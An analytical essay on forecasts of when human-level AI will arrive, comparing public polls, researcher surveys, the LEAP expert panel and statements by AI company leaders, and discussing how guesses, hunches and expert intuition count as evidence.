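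The polling company Ipsos asks a similar question every year and pairs it with one about the past, which allows a rough check on the forecasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces the results. In 2022, 60% of respondents across the countries surveyed agreed that AI products would profoundly change their daily life in the next three to five years, and 49% agreed that they had done so in the past three to five. By 2025 the figures were 67% and 53%.

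In 2022, 60% of respondents expected profound change. Three years later, the share who said they had experienced it had risen by only four points. This doesn't show that the 2022 respondents were wrong, because they had allowed up to five years and the list of countries surveyed had changed. But "profoundly" seems to be a weak test, since almost half of them thought that AI had already changed their lives profoundly when ChatGPT was at most a month old.

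Polls about AI and jobs get similar answers whether or not they specify a period. In August 2024, 64% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, according to Stanford HAI. In May 2026, 65% expected AI to decrease the number of jobs when CBS News (2026) asked without specifying a period. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, also with no period specified, in which 65% saw a "high risk" that AI would eliminate many jobs.

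These figures suggest that people were mostly saying whether they expected more or fewer jobs. But opinion was changing between the polls, which could have hidden an effect of the period. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points in a year, to 70%. Gallup (2026) also found more Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade.

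Even when a survey question names a year, the answers may reveal little about when people expect AI's effects to arrive. Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* reports that 55% of American adults expected AI's effect on employment opportunities by 2040 to be more negative than positive. Someone who expected mass lay-offs in 2027 and someone who expected them in 2039 would both have given that answer.

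### How people arrive at an answer

Before a pollster asks, few people have worked out when AI will match human experts. About half of the Americans in the Bryson Gillette survey said they had thought with some frequency about AI's long-term effects on society, but that is still far from having a date in mind. Most respondents probably improvise an answer from whatever they can recall in a few seconds. They may be sincere, but a different news story that morning or a different preceding question could have changed their answer.

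Some of what people recall is fiction. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an October 2026 report on a new poll, quotes a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota who brought up *Terminator* and said that people relate to it. He also said he could picture driverless trucks running day and night along the interstate, loading and unloading, which is work he knows well. A poll that recorded only his answer to a multiple-choice question would not show whether he had been thinking of the film or of trucking.

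News coverage also affects what people expect, though the effect of one story is easy to exaggerate. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their survey overlapped with the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, which might help explain respondents' confidence in medical advances. But the survey began in June 2024 and the prize was announced in October, near the end, so most respondents had probably already answered.

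The answer options also influence the result. In the Swedish survey, "6–10 years" was the most common answer for five of the six developments, including two as different as medical advances and machines that can do every job. It was the third of six options, and people may have chosen it to mean "fairly soon, but not yet". For superintelligence, the most common answer was "more than 20 years". In Zhang and Dafoe's results, the same few probabilities, such as 30%, 50%, 70% and 88%, keep appearing at different points in the distribution. This looks more like people choosing from a few familiar values than making fine estimates. Answers of 50% are especially hard to interpret, because some people use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea.

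A "don't know" option would identify some of the people who have no firm view. Pew's question about jobs offered "not sure", and 16% of Americans chose it. Zhang and Dafoe's published table has probabilities for all 2,000 respondents at every date, but when the same survey asked whether high-level machine intelligence would be good or bad for humanity, 18% chose "I don't know". Many of them presumably had no firm view about its date either. In the Swedish survey, respondents could express doubt only by skipping a question, and between 77 and 89 of the 1,026 are missing from the results for each development.

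The largest distortion may come from asking "whether" before "when". Suppose everyone in a country thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will ever be able to do all jobs. If they must choose between "will" and "will not", they should all choose "will not", and the survey will show that nobody expects it, whereas asking for probabilities would give 40%. People who answer "will not" are also never asked for a date, so all the dates come from the people most convinced that it will happen.

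The question format could explain much of the contrast between two survey results. In 2018, the median American gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years, while in 2024 only 13% of Swedes expected AI to do all jobs within ten years. The definitions and countries also differed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Researchers could measure it by giving two random halves of a sample the same definition, then asking one half for a yes or no and the other for a probability.

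A lesser problem with the yes/no format is that answering "will not" spares the respondent a follow-up question, so people who notice this may start choosing it to finish sooner. This can't explain the odd result in Sweden, though, because the superintelligence question came last and still got more yeses than the jobs question just before it.

Giving more weight to people who know about AI doesn't solve these problems, because it is hard to establish who they are. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 86% of high scorers thought that developers would build Expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, the figure was 71%, below the average for all adults. The Swedish study had only self-ratings, so its finding linking knowledge with later dates may partly reflect confidence. Bryson Gillette's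 test is also flawed, because some of its questions are about whether AI can deceive people or resist being shut down, and people who believe it already can are likely to expect more from future AI.

### What the public is in a position to know

Public opinion is poor evidence about when AI will reach a given capability, because most people have no information about it that specialists lack. Averaging a thousand guesses cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most people picked up from the same films and headlines.

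Public expectations are more useful as evidence about adoption, since the public will decide whether to use many of these products. People know what they have tried and whether they went back to it. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. People also know the parts of their jobs that a job description leaves out. In 2025, 11% of respondents to the Ipsos survey thought it very likely that AI would replace their current job within five years, while 56% thought it not likely. These figures had hardly changed since 2024. People may underestimate a threat to themselves, however. In the same survey, 22% thought it very likely that AI would change how they did their job in that time, which is closer to something they can observe.

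LEAP's public sample expects 20% of American adults to use an AI companion daily by 2040, while its experts expect 30%. The experts' forecast isn't obviously better. Although they may know more about what the products will be able to do, the public may have a better idea of how many people would want one.

Even on adoption, people's foresight is limited, because the products don't exist yet and employers or regulators will make many of the decisions for them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority of Americans say AI is developing faster than they had expected, which suggests that people have underestimated the pace so far. This is hard to reconcile with the AIMS medians of two to five years, unless people misremember what they expected or never held the views that the earlier survey recorded.

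Expectations can also affect what happens, whether or not they are accurate. Fors Connolly and colleagues argue that expectations influence which technologies people adopt, what they invest in and what they study. The Sentience Institute suggests that people who expect AGI within five years will be more willing to support legislation soon, and such laws might then delay AGI. In the poll that Birnbaum reports, 65% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their own community. Anyone estimating how quickly companies can build these centres would need to account for that opposition, even if the opponents have no idea when AGI will arrive.

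## What researchers, forecasters and company leaders expect

Specialists know far more than the public about how AI systems work, but their forecasts for when human-level AI will arrive vary at least as widely as the public's. In recent large surveys, researchers put it in the 2040s or around 2050, while most company leaders who give a date expect it before 2030. A few say it is already here.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

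Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of people who publish AI research. Each time, her team asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible.

| Survey | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Years away | Publication venues invited from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | Two |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | Two |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | Six |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | Six |

These dates come from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site. Sarma and colleagues give 2060 for the 2022 survey, so the next shift in the forecast was either 12 or 13 years. Portfolio sums up the series as a fall from 45 years to 18, but eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the first survey and the last, and the other 19 reflect a change in the answers.

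Most of that change came between 2022 and 2023. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT in between, but Grace's team also changed whom it invited. It had previously written to authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four more venues. The new invitees may explain some of the jump, but they can't explain why the date moved another five years closer in the 2024 survey, which used the same six venues.

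The number of respondents rose from 738 in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, when 15% of those contacted took part. For the 2024 survey, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 replies after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys, Grace explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that the team paid respondents so that people with no special interest would also answer. She also compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers who were undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for this would make the forecast earlier. Sarma and colleagues suggest the bias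 could also run the other way, because researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more willing to take part.

The survey likely included too few staff from the leading AI companies, which probably makes its 50% date somewhat too late, but only a large number of missing people would move the date far. Suppose company researchers should have made up an extra tenth of the sample, and all of them were 95% sure of HLMI by 2042. The combined chance for 2042 would rise from 50% to about 55%, which might bring the 50% date forward by two or three years. Someone who believes that company researchers know much more than their colleagues would give their answers more weight, and could then get a much earlier date.

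Researchers can publish on AI without having a view on when HLMI will arrive. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, and the questionnaire took about 15 minutes. Most of the dates are therefore hunches, though from people who know the technology. Grace calls them rough estimates. She argues that they are worth collecting because every AI policy already depends on someone's guess about the future, and the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

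A less demanding definition and a later survey date produce much earlier answers. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The median answer was therefore three to five years. However, 52.4% also said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of the sample must have said both this and that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. They may expect the breakthrough very soon, or may have answered each question without thinking about the other.

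Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future centre combined an Ipsos poll of the public with a canvass of experts, who wrote essays about AI's effects by 2040. Essays can describe consequences that a survey designer wouldn't have thought to ask about, but they don't provide dates to average or score.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute instead approached the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and AI researchers whom policymakers and business leaders would be most likely to consult, Gizmodo reports. It surveys them every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Because many of the same people answer again, the institute can tell whether individuals have changed their minds. AI Impacts can't easily do this because its respondents are largely new each time.

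In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the superforecasters and the experts both gave a median 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. This agreement is only modest evidence that the dates are about right, since the superforecasters probably drew on the same published research and on what experts had already said.

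The Forecasting Research Institute describes the AGI question in two ways. The main text of its post gives the 90th-percentile test, but a footnote describes a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and mentions no cost limit. The footnote's performance standard would be harder to meet, so a panelist who had it in mind could reasonably have given a later year.

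The groups disagreed more about a nearer event, when an AI model will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time on METR's benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. These dates may be too late. Three days before the survey closed, METR added the Mythos preview, which could complete longer tasks at that success rate than the 3 hours the median member of the public had forecast for the end of the year. The preview had doubled the previous record, and less than one and a half more doublings would reach eight hours. Many panelists had presumably answered before they could take this into account.

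The institute also asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9, 11% to Level 10 and the remaining 30% to lower levels.

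Experts thus gave a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. That is surprisingly high given their AGI forecast, which implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (an 80% chance before 2100, with a quarter of that probability falling by 2039). The impact figures are averages and the AGI figures are medians, so a minority with very high expectations could explain part of the difference. Some panelists may also think that AI could transform society without meeting such a demanding definition of AGI.

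The institute had asked the same question in summer 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most people's forecasts changed little over the nine months between surveys, but about 15% of people raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

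About two thirds of both the experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years (68.4% and 66.7%), compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. The experts were otherwise much more hopeful than the public. 72.7% of them expected AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. The relationship question didn't mention AI companions, and respondents might have been thinking of them or of children who ask a chatbot for advice instead of a friend. The question also didn't say how to judge whether people had become worse at forming relationships. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with clear outcomes, so there is no strong reason to prefer their answer here.

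Across LEAP's questions, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expects 10%. In the 2018 and 2023 surveys of Americans, by contrast, the public gave much earlier dates than specialists. The difference may be because LEAP's questions are about defined quantities, such as hours of work, while the 2023 survey left people to decide what "AGI" meant.

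Most LEAP experts expect slower progress than company leaders do. Gizmodo reported that they gave only a 23% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. The figure seems to be the share of panelists they expected to choose that scenario later, but it still suggests that most experts didn't expect it. In 2023, forecasters on Metaculus fell between the two groups, with a date of about 2032.

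### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

Tom's Guide compares two forecasts by Hassabis, five to ten years in December 2025 and two to three years in October 2026. The change in his expectations over those ten months looks much less dramatic in light of earlier interviews. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, quotes a shorter estimate from January 2025, and a Turkish report in Yeniçağ, *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*, gives a longer one from an interview that June. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares two more estimates, one from Davos and one from a talk at Stanford a few months later.

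| When Hassabis spoke | His forecast of AGI | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years away | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
| June 2025 | Perhaps a 50% chance in the next five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Yeniçağ |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Marcus |
| Late spring 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | Marcus |
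| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | Tom's Guide |

Hassabis's latest window lies inside the one he gave in January 2025, though in between his date moved later and then back. The Wall Street Journal's profile says that earlier in 2026 he had given three to five years, but other outlets give different figures. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) therefore describes exactly how his forecasts changed as disputed.

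Hassabis's forecast may have shifted partly because of what he counted as AGI. He has consistently defined it as a system with all human cognitive capabilities. At Davos he added physical intelligence, including elite athletes' control of their bodies, and said that robotics was still far from this. If his October forecast leaves that out, it sets a lower bar. Press reports also differ on his proposed Einstein test. In Free Press Journal's version, the AI starts from the knowledge available up to 1911, not 1901, and must derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

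Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has kept the same forecast for 15 years. In late 2011 he wrote on his blog that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He repeated this on a podcast in October 2023, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the forecast, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

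Legg now gives the date for "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Hassabis's definition of AGI is much closer to full AGI. Legg's figures would therefore put Hassabis's kind of AGI between about 2031 and 2034, even though the two founders seem to agree on 2028. Legg may also have had something harder than minimal AGI in mind in 2011, which would mean he has kept the year but lowered the standard.

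A forecast can stay the same even when the forecaster's view has changed a lot. Suppose that in 2011 Legg had spread his 50% evenly over the 17 years from 2012 to 2028. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026, and he had learned nothing else, his probability for the remaining two years should have fallen to about 11%. To still be at 50%, he would have needed a great deal of encouraging evidence. If he had instead put nearly all of the 50% on 2027 and 2028 from the start, he would have needed hardly any. He published only the 50% figure for 2028, not how he spread it across the years, so nobody else can tell how much the deep learning boom surprised him.

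### Other leaders, and the sceptics

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, and that it would clearly come within the next couple of years. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that he was describing an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though with uneven abilities. His percentage describes progress toward AGI rather than its probability or arrival date, and the last part of the work could be the slowest.

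Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived, but his example was an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. By Hassabis's or LEAP's definition, Huang was saying that AGI does not exist.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, forecast in January 2025 that AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, or by early 2028, according to Free Press Journal. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2024 that superintelligence could emerge in "a few thousand days", as quoted in IBM's *AI superintelligence*. That phrase is imprecise even though it counts in days. Three thousand days from then would end in late 2032, and five thousand in 2038, more than five years later.

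Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics, argued in an October 2025 keynote that AI models' improvement with more data and computing power is an observed trend, like the long run of faster computer chips, and has already begun to fade. The doubling of the longest 80% time horizon in spring 2026 counts against a general slowdown, although better training methods could have produced it without more data or computing power. Marcus also says he has heard for 25 years that a little more data would solve the remaining problems next year.

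He forecasts that AGI will not arrive this decade. He uses the definition Hassabis gave at Davos and says he agrees completely with Hassabis's forecast there of 2031 to 2036. So in January 2026, one of the field's most prominent sceptics and the head of one of its leading laboratories did not visibly disagree about the date. AGI in 2032 would fit both forecasts and come 18 years before the LEAP experts' median.

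The table puts the main forecasts beside the events they refer to.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Product outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so | Forecasting Research Institute |
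| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if so | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | System matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Middle answer 3–5 years | Playtech |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | Free Press Journal |
| Legg | September 2026 | Cognitive tasks that most people perform | 50% by 2028 | CNA |
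| Amodei | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to early 2028 | Free Press Journal |
| Brockman | 2026 | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | Within a couple of years | R&D World |
| Altman | 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | IBM |
| Huang | 2026 | Agent makes a short-lived billion-dollar app | Already achieved | R&D World |
| Marcus | 2026 | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical intelligence | Not this decade | Marcus |

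Definitions explain some of the spread, but not consistently. Huang gives the earliest date for the easiest event, as definitions would predict. But Hassabis's date is about two decades earlier than the LEAP experts', even though his event is among the hardest. Most of that gap must come from different beliefs about the technology, or from leaders saying something other than what they believe.

### Why a public date may differ from a private one

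AI companies need to raise very large sums before they can show what AGI would earn. Marcus calls the money now invested on the assumption that AGI is close "literally a trillion dollar bet". A chief executive who announced that AGI was 25 years away would find it hard to justify spending on that scale this year. He would also find it harder to recruit, since many of the best researchers want to work where they think AGI will first appear.

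Leaders may also want to warn people, as Hassabis has acknowledged doing with some of his urgent language. That doesn't necessarily mean he gave a false date, because someone who thinks AGI will probably take three to six years could just emphasize the three. But leaders also have a reason to avoid causing too much alarm, since it can lead to rules their company doesn't want. Hassabis also says that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

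Other pressures make public statements milder. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, says that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. His remarks, reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), concern danger more than dates. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that talk of super-AI provokes an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction. An executive who wants politicians to listen might therefore give a later year than he expects.

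Reputation matters to sceptics and academics too. A professor who forecasts AGI for 2029 may look foolish in three years, but would probably never have to answer for a forecast of 2060. Marcus has built much of his public profile on doubting the industry's claims, so changing his mind would also hurt his reputation. A company leader who names a near date is more likely to be embarrassed by a mistake, which counts slightly in favour of his sincerity. But the embarrassment may be small, because he can revise his forecast at the next interview.

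A leader's forecast is weaker evidence if they have a motive to exaggerate, but it still isn't evidence for the opposite. Suppose a leader who privately expects AGI by 2029 would say so in public 90% of the time, and one who doesn't expect it would still say so 60% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the leader expected it should raise that to only 60% after hearing the forecast. Changes in a leader's dates can be more informative than the dates themselves if the leader's incentives have stayed the same. Hassabis had a company to promote in both January 2026 and October, so promotion alone doesn't easily explain why his forecast moved from 5–10 years to 2–3 years.

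People with much less to gain financially have also shortened their forecasts. Yoshua Bengio, an academic pioneer of deep learning who chairs the International AI Safety Report, says researchers once thought this kind of AI was decades or centuries away, but that it might now be only a few years away. The respondents to the AI Impacts surveys, most of whom have no stake in the leading companies, brought their date forward by 19 years. Fundraising therefore can't fully explain why forecasts have become shorter, although it might explain why company leaders' are the shortest.

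### What insiders can see

Company leaders and their staff can fairly reply to the charge of bias that they see systems outsiders don't. They know how the next model performs and which research problems have recently become easier. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) fits this explanation. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Both groups expected AI to progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer of AI, but the academics were more sceptical that explosive growth would follow. Participants also worried that progress could speed up without outsiders noticing.

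But the same pattern could appear if insiders had no useful secrets. People who think AGI is near are more likely than doubters to choose a company that is trying to build it over a university. Legg, for example, became interested in AGI in 2001 after a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He had settled on 2028 by 2011, when no laboratory had an unreleased system anywhere near human level, so his date didn't come from anything he has seen inside Google since then.

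Inside knowledge is also more useful for near-term forecasts than for distant ones. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of the public one, its staff have an advantage in forecasting the next year or two, though an outsider could catch up by waiting six months. That lead can't by itself explain a twenty-year gap between Hassabis's forecast and the LEAP experts' forecast. Insiders may have a larger advantage in judging the rate of progress, especially if they can measure how much AI is already speeding up their own research. Their claim to that advantage would be far more convincing if they published the measurements.

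Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2026. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and over-represented members of safety teams, so the interviews don't show what the typical employee thinks. An anonymous survey of all technical staff at the leading companies, using LEAP's definition of AGI, would show whether employees privately agree with their leaders' forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

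## What a hunch is and when it counts as evidence

An anonymous survey of AI companies' staff could show what they privately expect, but not how much weight their expectations deserve. Most staff would probably report hunches, and the strength of a hunch as evidence depends largely on how the person formed it.

Suppose four people say that AGI will arrive in 2032. A student who has never thought about it names a year because someone asked her, so hers is a guess. A programmer is planning his career around the date, so his is a belief in the strong sense that he relies on it. A chip engineer has followed the growth of computing power for years and picks a date that seems to fit that trend, so hers is an informed estimate. A teacher has taken the date from a forecaster he trusts, so his view is deferential. All four dates are hunches, though the engineer might be able to turn hers into an explicit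 model.

Real forecasts often mix these types. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander bases his 2034 median for AGI partly on the trend in time horizons and partly on a feeling that harder-to-measure abilities are improving about as fast. He also says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines. Where two of its researchers disagree, he prefers the later dates, partly because he tends to agree with the researcher who gives them when they talk. He says his ten-year median for the diffusion gap probably won't make the experts "shout at me too hard".

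Few forecasters are this candid. Alexander's candor helps readers avoid counting some of the same evidence twice, which they would do if they treated him and the AI Futures Project as separate forecasters who happen to agree. To add his view to the project's, readers would need his independent impression, which is what he would believe from his own reasoning before deferring to anyone.

### What makes a guess reasonable

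Some guesses are better than others even before anyone knows the answer. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) describes a student, Latif, who is choosing between four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses about where he will go. "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although at 62% it is much more likely to be true than "Yale".

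Dorst and Mandelkern explain this as a trade-off between being right and narrowing down the possibilities. They score a guess as P × J^Q, where P is its probability, Q is the share of possible answers that it rules out, and J, which is at least 1, is how much the guesser values a specific answer. If J is 5, "Yale" scores 0.38 × 5^0.75, or about 1.27, and "Yale or Harvard" scores 0.68 × 5^0.5, or about 1.52. "Not Yale" is never the best guess, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" also rules out only one school and is more likely to be true.

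| Guess | Probability | Share of schools ruled out | Best guess when J is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 3/4 | Above 10.25 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 1/2 | 2.80 to 10.25 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1/4 | 1.67 to 2.80 |
| Any of the four | 100% | 0 | 1 to 1.67 |

*Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) offers a simpler account of the trade-off than the formula does. The trade-off helps in reading AI forecasts. A journalist wants one year for a headline, while a pension fund would rather have a range that is very likely to be right. An expert can tell the journalist "2032" and the fund "some time before 2060" without changing her mind.

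The best guess also depends on the question. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, supposes that James Bond has a 40% chance of being in London and a 20% chance of being in each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. The best guess for his city is London, but for his country it is Germany. Similarly, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2030–2034, and 14% to each of five alternatives: before 2030, 2035–2039, 2040–2044, 2045–2049, and 2050 or later (including never). She should answer "2030–2034" if asked which period she thinks it will be, but "no" if asked whether AGI will arrive before 2035, because she gives that only a 44% chance.

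A newspaper that printed both answers would make the forecaster look confused. Philosophers don't agree on how to resolve such conflicts, and *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that the usual solution, letting the meaning of a guess shift with the question, does not work. She could avoid the problem by giving her probabilities.

### Guessing and believing

A reasonable guess can be very unlikely to be true. In one of Holguín's lottery examples, one person holds 48 of the 100 tickets and 52 other people hold one each. "I think she'll win" is a sensible answer, even though she will probably lose. He argues that it is still sensible if she holds ten of 1,000 tickets and everyone else holds one, which gives her a 1% chance.

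Holguín doubts that people who answer like this can be described as guessing without believing, because "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is" makes no sense in ordinary English. On his account, to think something is to guess it, and the case for treating thinking and believing as the same is very strong. A reasonable guesser may still lack enough evidence to be sure, to state the guess as fact or to plan around it. A researcher can therefore sincerely say "I think AGI will arrive in the early 2030s" while giving it a 30% chance, but she would be foolish to stop paying into her pension because of it. The programmer who is planning his career around 2032 needs much better evidence than she needs to say what she thinks.

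Holguín also argues that people with identical probabilities can reasonably give different answers. One might name the most likely outcome, another the two most likely, and a third might say "I don't know". Survey respondents who name a year may therefore differ from those who choose "not sure" partly in how willing they are to commit themselves.

A change in someone's answer can mislead too. In his horse-race example, a horse with a 40% chance of winning is the favourite against rivals with 35% and 25%. If its chance rises to 45% while one rival's rises to 50%, people should stop guessing that it will win, even though it is more likely to win than before. Likewise, a forecaster who moves from "early 2030s" to "before 2030" may think the early 2030s more likely than they did before.

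### Epistemic-status labels

Some writers put an "epistemic status" at the top of a text to show how seriously to take it. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it, following Urban Dictionary, as a short disclaimer about how confident the author is, how much reputation they would stake on the text and what tests its thesis has passed. For an AI forecast, an author might write "a weekend's thinking, about 60% confident, no expert has read it". *Epistemic Status*, a post on Chris Krycho's website, credits the custom to the rationalist community, a loose online group interested in reasoning and probability whose sites include LessWrong and Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex.

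Epistemic status labels make it easier to publish uncertain ideas. *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, on Devon Zuegel's blog, describes a carefully researched essay that sat in a folder for years because its author could argue equally well for the opposite conclusion. The author had felt free to share the idea in conversation while admitting the doubt, and a label made it possible to do the same in print. Without labels, careful people would publish fewer of their hunches, so confident people's views would make up more of what readers see.

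But readers have to trust the author to choose an accurate label. Krycho's post carries the status "extremely confident", which is reasonable because it announces a new feature on his own website. After ten minutes' thought, someone could put the same label on a predicted date for AGI. More effort can also lower confidence, since a month of research may leave a forecaster less sure than she was at the start.

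Raemon's 2018 post *Feature Idea: Epistemic Status* proposed building an epistemic status label into LessWrong, and one commenter supported the idea only if authors had to choose from a fixed list. That would make labels easier to compare, though a word such as "likely" would still be vague. A commenter on the *Epistemic status* explainer suggested that authors disclose much more, including their starting assumptions, what kind of support their claims have, who has reviewed the claims and what shortcuts they took. Readers could use those details to judge the basis of a forecast. A bare statement of confidence is useful only if the author is right more often when more confident.

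### Intuition as recognition

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when experts' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that exposed flaws in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions worked. They report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they had expected to disagree on many points but agreed on most.

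One of their examples concerns nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they had been using. Some of these signs were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Until then, the nurses' judgements would have counted as hunches, but it would have been a serious mistake for a doctor to ignore them.

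To explain such skill, Kahneman and Klein adopt a 1992 account by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology. Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The nurse recognizes that a baby is sick much as anyone recognizes that a friend is tired. Chess masters learn to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over years of play.

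This explanation implies that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler likewise say in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces expertise only if the feedback is immediate and accurate, which requires a predictable task. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn which bets pay off over time.

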